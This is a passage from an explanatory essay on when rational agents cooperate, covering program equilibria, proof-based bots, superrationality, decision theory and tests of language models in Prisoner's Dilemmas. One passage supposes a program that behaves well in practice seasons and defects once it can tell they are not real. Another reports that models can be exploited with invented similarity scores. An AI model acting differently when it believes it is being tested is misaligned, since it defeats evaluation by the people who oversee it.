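According to MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?*, Gauthier replies that if it was rational to acquire the disposition, it is also rational to act on it towards similar agents. On this view, Parfit and Kavka are wrong to judge each act separately. An agent that reconsiders every promise when the time comes to keep it is a straightforward maximiser, and translucent straightforward maximisers miss many of the benefits of cooperation.

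This principle seems to justify too much. A rich enough eccentric could make it worth acquiring almost any disposition, even one to hurt yourself whenever you hear a certain word. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier proposed a narrower test, under which an agent should carry out a plan if it will still do better than if it had never adopted the plan. Holding back passes this test because Brant gets 3 instead of the 1 it would have got without the agreement. Carrying out a failed threat to overfish for ten years does not pass, because Brant would have done better never to make the threat.

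Mintoff explains that Gauthier's theory of morality also requires people to do what they *would* have agreed to in an ideal bargain, not just to keep their actual promises. A town could keep every treaty it has signed and still feel no obligation to follow treaties it merely would have signed.

To predict Brant's behaviour, Ashby needs to know whether Brant will keep its promise. It doesn't need to settle whether Gauthier is right about rationality, but that question still has practical consequences, because Brant may send its boats out if it comes to agree with Parfit halfway through the season.

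### Programs that can read each other

Computer programs offer a cleaner case, because a program can't deviate from its code. Suppose each town submits a program that reads the other program's source code and then cooperates or defects in the fishing game. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither town can gain by submitting a different program. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004, although Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard had already shown in the 1980s that such programs could cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

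The simplest cooperative program, often called CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both towns submit CliqueBot, each gets 3. A town that submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither town gains by switching.

Tennenholtz used programs of this type to prove a folk theorem. The programs can sustain any payoffs that the players could reach by randomising independently, provided each player gets at least its floor. The result resembles the one for the commitment devices of Kalai and colleagues, but here the devices are ordinary programs.

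CliqueBot is fragile, however. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that two communities might write slightly different versions of it, which would defect against each other. Even a renamed variable would cause this, so Ashby's and Brant's programmers would have to agree on every character of the code beforehand.

Caspar Oesterheld proposed a more robust program in 2019, which I will call the simulator. It works as follows:

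1. With a small probability *e*, cooperate at once.
2. Otherwise, run the other program against this one, see what it does, and do the same.

When two simulators meet, their chain of simulations ends with probability 1, because each simulation has a chance *e* of stopping. If *e* is 0.1, the chain is ten programs long on average, including the original. The last program cooperates and each earlier one copies the program it simulates, so both original programs always cooperate.

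The value of *e* matters because a program that cooperates with probability *e* regardless of what its counterpart does can be exploited. Suppose Ashby submits the simulator and Brant submits a program that always defects. The simulator cooperates with probability *e* and defects otherwise, so Brant gets 5*e* + (1 − *e*) = 1 + 4*e*. This is more than 3 only if *e* exceeds 1/2.

A program that defects only occasionally is harder to deter. Suppose Brant's program defects at random with probability *d*. The simulator runs its own separate simulation of Brant's program, so it defects with probability (1 − *e*)*d*, independently of what Brant's program does in the real game. Brant's expected payoff comes to

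3 + (3*e* − 1)*d* − (1 − *e*)*d*².

When *d* is very small, the last term hardly matters, and Brant gains by defecting if *e* exceeds 1/3. If *e* is 0.4, for example, always defecting gives Brant 2.6, but defecting one time in six gives it slightly more than 3. Two simulators are therefore in equilibrium in the fishing game if *e* is no more than 1/3. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives a limit of 2/3, but for a game in which exploiting the other player yields 4 instead of 5.

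### Cooperation by proof

A program can also try to prove what the other one will do. Bárász and colleagues published such a program, called FairBot, in 2014. It searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. Later papers call it DUPOC or DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Its proofs start from Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers. Peano arithmetic can also express statements about programs and proofs, because we can encode both as numbers.

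DupocBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates and defects against one that always defects. Its behaviour against a copy of itself is less obvious. Each copy will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will, so one might expect both proof searches to fail.

In fact they both succeed, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. For any sentence P, if arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then arithmetic can prove P. Let P be the sentence "DupocBot cooperates with its copy". The argument then goes:

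1. Suppose P is provable.
2. DupocBot searches for a proof of exactly this sentence, so it will find one.
3. When it finds one, it cooperates, so P is true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 use only DupocBot's code, and arithmetic can follow the same reasoning. Arithmetic therefore proves "if P is provable, then P is true".
5. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves P.
6. Both copies therefore find a proof, and both cooperate.

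Löb's theorem does the surprising part of the work in step 5. Its proof uses a sentence that refers to itself:

1. A method of Kurt Gödel's lets us construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P".
2. Suppose L is provable. Then arithmetic proves "if L is provable, then P", since that is equivalent to L.
3. Arithmetic can also check the proof of L, so it proves "L is provable".
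4. Combining these two results, arithmetic proves P. So if L is provable, P is provable.
5. We assumed that arithmetic proves "if P is provable, then P is true". So if L is provable, P is true.
6. But that is just what L is equivalent to, so we have now proved L.
7. Since L is provable, P is true by step 5. Arithmetic can carry out this whole argument, so it proves P.

If everything provable in arithmetic is true, DupocBot also cannot be exploited, because it cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it. A town facing DupocBot can get 3 by cooperating and at most 1 by defecting, so two DupocBots form a program equilibrium.

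No real computer can search through infinitely many proofs. Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that a version of DupocBot that considers only proofs up to a certain length still cooperates with itself if the limit is high enough. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, proved this for a specific proof system and checked the result in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. Critch's argument assumed that the system can verify its own proofs with fairly little work. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound on the work required and showed that it is enough.

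### How different programs treat each other

The robustness of these programs depends on whether they cooperate with programs other than their own copies. Oesterheld proved that DupocBot and the simulator cooperate with each other. The simulator either cooperates at once or copies DupocBot, so it is provable in arithmetic that if DupocBot cooperates, the simulator does too. DupocBot cooperates if it can prove that the simulator will. Therefore, if the simulator's cooperation is provable, the simulator cooperates. By Löb's theorem, its cooperation is then provable, so both programs cooperate.

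The table shows each row program's payoff against each column program, using the fishing game's payoffs and *e* = 0.1.

| | Always cooperates | Always defects | CliqueBot | Simulator | DupocBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Always defects | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 1 |
| CliqueBot | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Simulator | 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3 | 3 |
| DupocBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

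PrudentBot, another program from the 2014 paper, takes advantage of a program that always cooperates, which neither the simulator nor DupocBot does. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. A program that always cooperates fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it.

When the opponent also searches for proofs, PrudentBot has to prove that one of the opponent's searches will fail. It cannot prove this from arithmetic alone, because if arithmetic contained a contradiction, every statement would be provable and every search would succeed. PrudentBot therefore also assumes that arithmetic is consistent.

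PrudentBot needs a further adjustment to cooperate with the simulator, which cooperates with probability *e* even against an unconditional defector. If PrudentBot requires its opponent to be certain to defect against an unconditional defector, the simulator fails the test and PrudentBot defects. Oesterheld's version lowers the requirement from certainty to a minimum probability. When *e* is 0.1, the two programs cooperate if that minimum is no higher than 0.9.

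Small changes to a program's rule can have effects that are hard to foresee. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Two CupodBots defect against each other, even though their rule sounds more generous than DupocBot's. CupodBot's code is DupocBot's with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped, so the argument from Löb's theorem now leads to mutual defection.

Critch and colleagues had left open what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. Duclaux and colleagues answered this for their proof system using the same kind of symmetry. Swapping the names of the two actions throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. They used this to show that a program and its swapped version, such as DupocBot and CupodBot, always take opposite actions when they meet. DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects, so DupocBot must defect and CupodBot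 cooperate. In the fishing game, that would give DupocBot's owner 5 and CupodBot's owner 0.

They also corrected a published example about a program called DIMCID, which defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the other's defection. Critch and colleagues had stated that it would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator, but it defects against everyone once the limit on proof length is high enough. If DIMCID's defection is provable, then "if DIMCID cooperates, the other defects" is also provable, because the "if" part is provably false. DIMCID finds that proof and defects. Since DIMCID defects if its defection is provable, Löb's theorem implies that its defection is provable, and so it defects.

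The outcome of some simple pairings is still unknown. One example is DupocBot against a program that searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. This program's search fails against DupocBot, so it cooperates. DupocBot will cooperate too if it can prove this, but the proof must show that the other program's search fails, and it may be longer than DupocBot's search allows. Duclaux and colleagues showed that finding a short enough proof would settle an open question in logic about how briefly a proof system can show that it contains no short contradictions. A negotiator may therefore be unable to predict how two programs will treat each other, even with the full code of both.

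### What simulation can sustain

Proofs about another agent's behaviour are also hard to find when that agent is a large neural network. Simulation only requires being able to run the other agent's program, so Cooper and colleagues ask how much of Tennenholtz's folk theorem can be recovered using simulation instead.

In some games, a player must look at the other program more than once. Suppose Ashby has $3 and can keep it or send it to Brant. If Ashby sends it, the money doubles to $6, and Brant can keep everything or return $4. Suppose Ashby's program simulates Brant's once and sends the money if the simulated Brant is fair. If Brant's program is greedy at random with probability *d*, Brant expects

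(1 − *d*)(2 + 4*d*).

Brant expects 2 if it is always fair but 2.25 if it is greedy a quarter of the time. Suppose instead that Ashby's program runs two independent simulations and sends the money only if Brant is fair in both. If Brant is greedy with probability *d*, it expects (1 − *d*)²(2 + 4*d*), which is never more than 2, so it does best to be fair every time.

With three or more players, the original simulator may never stop. If each program runs two others, and each of those runs two more, the simulations can multiply faster than they finish. Cooper and colleagues show that when *e* is below 1/2, the whole process ends with probability at most *e*/(1 − *e*), which is 1/9 when *e* is 0.1.

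Their solution assigns each program a round in an imaginary repeated game. A program draws random numbers until one falls below *e*, and the number of earlier draws is the number of rounds that have already taken place. If there were none, it acts at once. Otherwise it simulates every program at each earlier round, by supplying random numbers that correspond to that round, and responds to the resulting history. Every simulation is of an earlier round, so the process must end. A simulated program can't determine whether it is in the final round, just as players in a repeated game may not know which round is the last.

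If all the programs share random numbers, they can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player more than its floor. DiGiovanni and Clifton use a related method for programs that disclose private information.

Without shared random numbers, simulation achieves less. Cooper and colleagues give the example of three pirates with 30 pieces of gold. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If one runs off with the gold while the others cooperate, he gets 14 and they get nothing. Any two pirates can prevent this by both hiring lawyers, but then all three get 9. One lawyer can't stop a theft, because the victim can't pay.

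Suppose the first pirate's program defects with probability 3/4. The other two programs detect this by simulation, but since they draw their random numbers separately, they don't always respond together. Even if each hires a lawyer with probability 3/4, both do so only 9/16 of the time. The first pirate then expects 10.75, more than the 10 it gets by cooperating. The others could respond by running off with gold themselves, but the first pirate would still expect about 10.66.

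With shared random numbers, the two pirates can hire their lawyers in the same cases, and mutual cooperation becomes stable. Cooper and colleagues proved that without shared random numbers, no program that relies only on simulation can sustain mutual cooperation, except programs that never finish running when they detect a defection. Tennenholtz's theorem shows that programs that compare code can sustain it, so simulation without shared randomness can achieve less than comparing code. But such simulation can still recover almost all the payoffs in Tennenholtz's theorem when each player's action adds a fixed amount to everyone's payoff, whatever the others do. It is still unknown exactly which outcomes it can sustain in other games.

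### Agents with adjustable settings

Programs that cooperate by proof or simulation follow a definite rule, whereas a neural network's behaviour depends on many numerical settings. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026) study a simple version of this dependence in *Parametric Open Source Games*. Each player chooses one number, and its probability of cooperating rises with its own number plus *γ* times the other player's number. The coupling *γ* measures how strongly each player's behaviour responds to the other's number.

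Suppose both towns start with a setting of zero, so each cooperates half the time. If Ashby raises its setting slightly, it becomes more likely to hold back, which lowers its payoff by 1.5 per unit of added probability. But Brant also becomes more likely to hold back, which raises Ashby's payoff by 3.5 per unit of Brant's added probability. A selfish Ashby that adjusts its setting in small steps will therefore move towards cooperation if 3.5*γ* exceeds 1.5, or *γ* exceeds 3/7. This agrees with the general threshold that Todorov and colleagues derive, and their simulations of four standard games match it closely.

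We can infer from the threshold only which way the players will move at first. To find out whether full cooperation is stable, Todorov and colleagues hold one player at its most cooperative setting and check whether the other gains by moving away. Suppose *γ* is 0.6 and settings run from −10 to 10. If Brant stays at 10 and Ashby moves to −10, Ashby almost always defects while Brant still cooperates about 98% of the time, so Ashby gets about 4.9 instead of 3. Although the towns would start by moving towards cooperation, full cooperation would therefore not be an equilibrium.

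Todorov and colleagues also let neural networks learn how strongly to respond to each other. Networks that started above the threshold reached high total payoffs. Those that initially responded to neither player's setting did not reliably learn to cooperate, even though they could represent the cooperative solution. The model gives each player full access to the other's settings, which real negotiators are unlikely to have.

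### When the counterpart is only partly visible

Ashby may have to judge from Brant's record whether Brant is constrained. Suppose Ashby correctly identifies 80% of constrained towns and mistakes 20% of straightforward ones for constrained. If half of all towns are constrained, a town that looks constrained has an 80% chance of being so. If only one town in ten is constrained, the chance falls to about 31%. A constrained Ashby should hold back only if it believes Brant is more than one-third likely to do the same, so in the second case it should overfish even though Brant looks constrained.

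Ashby should also consider what Brant can see. Capraro and Halpern (2016) use this idea in *Translucent Players* to explain why people in experiments often cooperate when defecting would earn them more. Standard theory assumes that players are opaque, so that if one changes its plan, the others carry on as before. Suppose instead that Ashby plans to hold back and thinks that if it switched to overfishing, Brant would find out with probability *a* and overfish too. If Ashby is otherwise sure that Brant will hold back, switching has an expected payoff of 5 − 4*a*, so Ashby should stick to its plan when *a* is at least 1/2. If Ashby initially thinks Brant is only 50% likely to hold back, *a* must be at least 3/4.

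Duclaux and colleagues ask the same question about programs. In their model, a program receives probabilities for which opponent it is facing, rather than the opponent's code, and the designer of the game decides how much these probabilities reveal. For each possible opponent, a version of DupocBot for this setting tries to prove that the opponent would cooperate if told exactly which program it was facing. It then adds up the probabilities of the opponents for which it finds a proof, and cooperates if the total reaches a chosen threshold.

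This version is no longer safe from exploitation. Suppose it assigns an 80% probability to Brant having submitted DupocBot and 20% to an unconditional defector. It cooperates because 80% exceeds its threshold of 70%. But if these probabilities would be the same whichever program Brant submitted, Brant does best to submit the defector and get a payoff of 5. The 80% estimate may have been accurate for past opponents, but it gives Brant no reason to behave like them.

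Duclaux and colleagues call this an undetectable deviation. A player has undetectable deviations if, for any program it might submit and any information it might receive, it can switch to a program that looks the same to the other player but takes whatever action the deviating player chooses. They proved that if both players have undetectable deviations, equilibria in which neither player randomises over programs produce exactly the same outcomes as in the original game, so both towns in the fishing game overfish.

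The theorem applies even when the players know a lot about each other. Ashby might know who built Brant's program, which language it uses and how long it is. None of this helps if Brant could have submitted a defecting program with the same builder, language and length. Ashby needs information that would have been different if Brant had been planning to defect. He can't get it from even a hundred practice seasons if Brant's program can distinguish them from real ones.

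More transparency doesn't necessarily make cooperation easier. It exposes deviations that would otherwise go unnoticed, but it also changes the information that programs act on, and Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether every outcome that is stable with less information remains stable with more. Oesterheld and colleagues have studied games in which each program learns only a single number, which measures how similar the other program is to itself. That may be enough for cooperation between agents that know little else about each other.

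## When is it rational to choose as if everyone who reasons like you will choose the same way?

Suppose Ashby and Brant will play the fishing game only once and can't write a treaty, post deposits or read each other's programs. The only useful thing Ashby knows about Brant is that the two towns think about such problems in much the same way. Some philosophers and computer scientists believe this alone can be a reason for both to hold back.

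### Hofstadter's argument

In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter sent a Prisoner's Dilemma to twenty friends and asked them not to consult anyone. Each replied with C for cooperate or D for defect, and Hofstadter counted the reply as a move against each of the other nineteen players. The payoffs were those of the fishing game, in dollars. Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, gives the argument he had hoped his friends would find:

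1. All the players are in the same situation, and they all decide by reasoning alone.
2. If reasoning dictates an answer, it dictates the same answer to everyone, just as any two schoolchildren who correctly divide 507 by 13 get 39.
3. So either all the players cooperate or they all defect.
4. Each gets $57 if they all cooperate and $19 if they all defect.
5. So reasoning dictates cooperation.

Hofstadter answers the objection that this reasoning sounds like a belief in telepathy by imagining a pile of sealed envelopes containing other people's answers to the division problem. If you first write 49 and then correct it to 39, the answers in the envelopes don't change, but you now expect them to be 39. A player who comes to see that reason favours cooperation should likewise expect that the others saw it, even if they posted their replies last week.

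Hofstadter calls reasoners superrational if they are rational, rely on one another to be rational, rely on one another to rely on this, and so on. Most of his friends did not reason this way when they played a prisoner's dilemma for money. Fourteen defected and got $43 each, while the six who cooperated got $15 each. Some of the six had other reasons for cooperating. One tossed a coin, and another did not want to go on record in an international journal as a defector.

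Even a little doubt about what the others will do can undo this reasoning. The logician Bob Wolf proposed a game in which twenty people each sit in front of a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who refrained get nothing. Refraining is worth more than $100 on average only if each of the other nineteen has at least an 89% chance of refraining. Hofstadter noticed that if you waver slightly, you should expect the others to waver too, which gives you all more reason to push, and Wolf said he would push.

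### Universalising a procedure instead of an act

In the Platonia Dilemma, another of Hofstadter's cases, a trillionaire offers a billion dollars to twenty leading rational thinkers who cannot contact one another. Any of them may send in their name, but the trillionaire pays only if exactly one person does. Asking what would happen if everybody did the same does not help here, because nobody wins if they all send their names or if they all stay silent.

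Hofstadter's solution is to universalise a procedure. Each player rolls a die that comes up "send" with probability *p* and does whatever the die indicates. The chance that exactly one name arrives is

20*p*(1 − *p*)¹⁹,

which is largest when *p* is 1/20. The group then wins about 38% of the time, and each player has a chance of about 1.9%. All twenty follow the same procedure, but the die usually leads them to different acts.

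A player whose die comes up "don't send" will be tempted to send anyway, because someone who always sent would win about 38% of the time instead of 1.9% if the others kept to their dice. Hofstadter answers that a person who would do this never really decided to abide by the die. For players who doubt their willpower, he imagines a button that rolls the die and acts on the result at once. The button is an ordinary commitment device, and without it the player faces much the same difficulty as in Kavka's toxin puzzle.

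Tohmé and Viglizzo (2018), in *Superrational types*, give a formal definition. Suppose all players have the same actions available, and let π*ᵢ* be player *i*'s payoff. An action *a*\* is superrationally justifiable if, for every player *i* and every action *a*,

π*ᵢ*(*a*\*, …, *a*\*) ≥ π*ᵢ*(*a*, …, *a*).

In other words, everyone does at least as well when they all choose *a*\* as when they all choose anything else. The definition also covers procedures if we let *a* stand for a set of probabilities. Tohmé and Viglizzo prove that a best common action and a best common procedure always exist in symmetric games, where swapping the players' places swaps their payoffs. The definition does not give a player any reason to expect the others to choose the same way, so Tohmé and Viglizzo add a model of beliefs that restricts which choices a player considers possible.

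In the fishing game, if both towns hold back with probability *p*, each expects a payoff of 1 + 3*p* − *p*². This is largest when *p* is 1, so both always hold back. If a lone overfisher got 9 instead of 5, the expected payoff would be 1 + 7*p* − 5*p*², which is largest when *p* is 0.7. Superrational towns would then overfish 30% of the time and expect 3.45 each, more than the 3 they would get from always holding back. The players in *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* (2015) also randomise when the temptation to defect is high enough.

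A common procedure works badly when the players need to do different things and have nothing to tell them apart. Suppose two boats each gain 1 if they go to different bays and nothing if they go to the same one. The best they can do with a common procedure is for each to toss a coin, which succeeds half the time. They would succeed every time if one always went north and the other always went south. A shared rule such as "the boat from the northern shore goes north" would achieve this, provided both boats already had it. Similarly, *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) reports that knowing they are playing against a copy of themselves helps some language models in games where the players need to match, but can hurt when they need to differ.

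### Likeness is not influence

The obvious objection is that Ashby's choice has no effect on Brant's. Whatever Brant does, Ashby gets more by overfishing, and the towns' similarity doesn't change the payoffs. Binmore's *Game Theory: A Very Short Introduction* (2007) calls the superrational argument "the fallacy of the twins". Binmore accepts that two rational people with the same problem will choose the same action. But one of the two actions is irrational, so a player cannot assume that a rational opponent will match her whichever action she chooses.

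Binmore finds the same mistake in the claim that every vote counts because thousands of like-minded people will vote as you do. If you stay at home, they will still vote. *Why all the fuss?* (Binmore, 2015) criticises the parental question "Suppose everybody behaved like that?", which the young Binmore silently answered with "I am not everybody; I am just me."

This objection exposes a gap between the third and fifth steps of Hofstadter's argument. The schoolchildren all write 39 because each of them works out that answer, not because they would like everyone to write it. Someone who finds the dominance argument convincing can therefore accept that all rational players will choose alike, and conclude that they will all defect. To get from "we will choose alike" to "we should cooperate", Hofstadter needs the further principle that each player should compare the two uniform outcomes.

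Evidential decision theory supplies one. It recommends the act with the highest expected payoff given that the agent performs it, so Ashby should count what its choice indicates about Brant as well as what the choice causes. Causal decision theory counts only what the choice causes. Suppose that whichever action Ashby takes, Brant takes the same one with probability *m*. Ashby then expects 3*m* if it holds back and *m* + 5(1 − *m*) if it overfishes. Holding back is better when

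3*m* > 5 − 4*m*,

or when *m* is above 5/7, about 71%. The towns need not be exact copies.

This threshold is easy to misapply by using the overall rate at which towns match. If 90% of towns overfish and each decides independently, two towns will match 82% of the time, well above 5/7. But Ashby's choice is then no evidence of Brant's, and Ashby expects 0.3 if it holds back and 1.4 if it overfishes. Ashby's decision should depend on how much more likely Brant is to hold back when Ashby does than when Ashby overfishes. Hofstadter's friends show no sign of such a link. A cooperator among them faced 5 cooperators among the other 19 players, and a defector faced 6.

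The calculation also assumes that Brant does the opposite of Ashby whenever the two towns don't reason the same way. Suppose instead that Brant copies Ashby's reasoning with probability *s* and otherwise overfishes regardless of what Ashby does. Holding back is then worth 3*s* to Ashby and overfishing is worth 1, so the threshold falls to 1/3.

Philosophers have mostly argued about such cases through Newcomb's problem. In Binmore's version, Alice may take the first of two boxes or both. The second box holds $1. Bob has put $2 in the first box if he predicted that she would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If his prediction is right with probability *m*, taking one box is worth 2*m* on average and taking both is worth 3 − 2*m*, so the evidential theory favours one box when *m* is above 3/4. But the contents are already fixed, so taking both always gets her a dollar more. In the 1970s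 Steven Brams and David Lewis pointed out that a Prisoner's Dilemma against a similar opponent closely resembles this problem. Binmore thinks a perfect prediction makes the story contradictory, because Bob can't know Alice's choice before she makes it if she is free to choose either way.

Causal theorists also point out that evidence can be a bad guide to action. Towns that send for a doctor have more sickness than towns that don't, but a sick town shouldn't send the doctor away to get better news about its health. Defenders of the evidential theory usually reply that the town already knows its symptoms, so sending for the doctor gives it no new evidence about its health. But this reply can weaken the case for superrationality. If Ashby already knows its own inclinations, and shares only those with Brant, its final choice may add no evidence about what Brant will do.

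The reply does not weaken the case when both agents reach their final choice by running the same calculation. Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed, starts from this situation. It tells an agent to ask which output of its decision procedure would have the best results, counting every place where that procedure runs. If Ashby and Brant use the same program with the same inputs, they get the same output, so the towns can only get 3 each or 1 each. Binmore nearly agrees about this case. He accepts the twins' reasoning when their behaviour has a single genetic cause, but says that they are then playing a game with one player. The dispute is therefore partly about what to call the game when the agents are exact copies, though it remains a disagreement about what to do when the towns are only somewhat alike.

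### Agents that can see how similar they are

One way to avoid this dispute is to move the decision back a step, from choosing an action to choosing a policy. In the games mentioned earlier from *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023), two people each submit a policy whose only input is a number measuring how different the two policies are. Submitting a less cooperative policy changes this number, and so changes how the other policy behaves. Because similarity has a causal influence here, even a causal decision theorist can value it.

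In the main example, each person gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Each person chooses a threshold for their policy, which cooperates if the difference it observes is no larger than that threshold. The observed difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 1, both policies always cooperate. If one person lowers their threshold to 0.9, their policy defects 20% of the time, because its threshold is lower and the gap is wider, and the other policy defects 10% of the time. The person gains 0.2 from defecting but loses 0.3 from the other policy's defection, so it is better to leave the threshold at 1.

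Full cooperation would not be stable with the fishing game's payoffs, because overfishing while the other town holds back gains 2 instead of 1. The highest stable common threshold is then 2/3, at which each town holds back two-thirds of the time and receives an average payoff of about 2.56.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem for policies that choose actions based on how much the players' policies differ. With a suitable measure of difference, these policies can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least the payoff it can guarantee itself, just as programs that read each other's code can. More natural measures of difference allow fewer outcomes. Suppose the game is symmetric, each player's action adds a fixed amount to each payoff whatever the other does, and the measure meets some reasonable conditions, such as being smallest for exact copies. Then any equilibrium that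 no other equilibrium improves on for both players gives them equal payoffs. Unequal agreements are hard to sustain through similarity because they require the players to treat each other differently, which makes their policies less alike.

The researchers also trained neural networks in a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation paid −1 and mutual defection −5. Networks that only learned to respond to each other ended up at or close to mutual defection in all 26 runs. In another 28 runs, each network first learned to do well against both a copy of itself and a randomly generated opponent. In 26 of these runs the networks then reached partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77. The networks had cooperated almost fully after the first stage but became less cooperative while training against each other.

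Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave similarity scores to nine language models in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Six always defected at a score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but not at all at the highest scores. The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated largely because they expected to gain by it. Superrational arguments became more common as the score rose.

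Their model of this reasoning uses *b*, the chance that the other player will make the same change of plan as you. This differs from the matching probability *m*. Suppose both towns plan to hold back, and Ashby considers overfishing with a small probability ε. Ashby gains 2ε directly but loses 3*b*ε because Brant may make the same change, so the plan is stable when *b* is at least 2/3. The model gives the ordinary Nash equilibrium when *b* is 0 and the best common procedure when *b* is 1. With many players, even a high *b* may not be enough. For ten players and a *b* of 0.95, the model's general guarantee allows a loss of up to 37% of the range of payoffs.

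The source of the scores had less effect on the models' choices. Most responded in much the same way whether the score was said to measure agreement on moral dilemmas or on random coin tosses. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly ignored scores based on random events, and they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when such a score was 100%. The models also rated themselves as highly similar to others after reading their explanations. A negotiator could exploit these tendencies by inventing a score, and Kundu and colleagues warn against using signals that nobody can verify.

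### Cooperating with agents nobody can contact

If correlation alone can justify cooperation, the parties don't need to meet, communicate or even affect each other. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* applies this to a universe so large that it probably contains many agents who reason as we do but are too far away for any signal to reach us. Some of them will have different values. Giving some weight to their values is evidence that they give some weight to ours. These agents face an enormous Prisoner's Dilemma, because any of them could keep all its resources for its own goals without anyone finding out.

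They would also have to agree on how much weight each set of values should get. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) therefore treats this as a bargaining problem, although the agents never actually bargain. Each agent privately works out what compromise the others would settle on. Treutlein suggests the Nash bargaining solution as a natural focus for their expectations, and shows that the outcome is efficient only if they all maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's utilities.

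In one of Treutlein's examples, there are equally many agents of two types. Each has one unit of resources to divide between its own type's goal and the other's, and spending *x* on a goal produces √*x*. The first small amount spent on a goal therefore does more good than the last, which makes trade worthwhile. Let *q* be an agent's estimate of the chance that any other agent is of the other type. It may be less than 1/2 even though the types are equally common, because an agent's own values are some evidence that the agents it resembles share them. If everyone gives a share *x* to the other type's goal, each expects a payoff proportional to

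(1 − *q*)√(1 − *x*) + *q*√*x*.

| *q* | Best share for the other goal | Gain over spending everything on one's own |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 50% | 41% |
| 1/4 | 10% | 5.4% |
| 1/10 | 1.2% | 0.6% |

As *q* falls, the gains shrink roughly with its square, because partners are less likely to exist and everyone spends less on them. If the benefits of spending level off more sharply, as with a logarithm, the gains shrink more slowly.

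Treutlein uses dependency equilibria, a concept from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, to describe when such cooperation is stable. A dependency equilibrium is a joint probability distribution over everyone's actions in which each action a player might take has the highest expected payoff, given what it indicates about what the others will do. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is one example. But Treutlein proves that every Pareto improvement on an ordinary equilibrium is also a dependency equilibrium, so the agents still have very many compromises to choose from.

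Choosing the disagreement point is also harder without real negotiations that could break down. The natural candidate is what happens if each agent pursues only its own goals. Treutlein shows that with this choice there may be no stable compromise for everyone, because two parties can cooperate in a way that leaves a third worse off than if nobody had cooperated, and those two would do worse in any agreement that compensated the third. The scheme also gives a causal decision theorist no reason to cooperate, since nothing anyone does here can change what happens there.

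### When the parties differ

Hofstadter's argument works only if the players' situations are interchangeable. Suppose Ashby and Brant want to run a joint patrol. Ashby gets 2 if they both go at dawn and 1 if they both go at dusk, Brant gets the reverse, and both get nothing if they go at different times. If they must choose the same time, Ashby wants dawn and Brant wants dusk. Tohmé and Viglizzo conclude that a game with these payoffs has no superrational solution, even if the players randomise.

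But we can also describe the options as "my favourite time" and "the other town's favourite time". The game is then symmetric, and the towns miss each other if both choose their own favourite or both defer. The best common procedure is for each to choose its favourite with probability 1/2, which gives each an expected payoff of 0.75. If the towns can watch the same coin toss, they can adopt the rule "patrol at dawn on heads and at dusk on tails" and get an expected 1.5 each. The game's payoffs are the same throughout, and only the description of what counts as doing the same thing has changed.

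Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, extends superrational reasoning to games without symmetry by dropping the idea of identical actions. Fourny's players assume that the others would have correctly foreseen any choice they made. An outcome that gives a player less than it could guarantee itself can't be a correct prediction, because the player would do something else. The procedure removes these outcomes, works out what each player can guarantee given the ones that remain, and repeats. In this example from the paper, Ashby chooses the row and Brant the column:

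| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| Middle | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
| Bottom | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

The only Nash equilibrium is Bottom and Right, which gives Ashby 5 and Brant 6. Ashby can guarantee itself 5 by choosing Bottom, and Brant can guarantee itself 3 by choosing Right. Three outcomes give both towns at least that much, with payoffs to Ashby and Brant of 6 and 8, 8 and 5, and 5 and 6. If only these outcomes are considered, Ashby is sure of at least 6 if it chooses Top, and Brant is sure of 8 if it chooses Left. Only Top and Left gives both towns at least these higher amounts, and both do better there than in the Nash equilibrium.

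Fourny proves that if any outcome survives, it is unique and Pareto-optimal. In the opening-day game of Chicken, however, none survives. The first round eliminates the collision, so a town that dares is then sure of 5. Each town therefore rejects any outcome that gives it less, which eliminates all the remaining outcomes.

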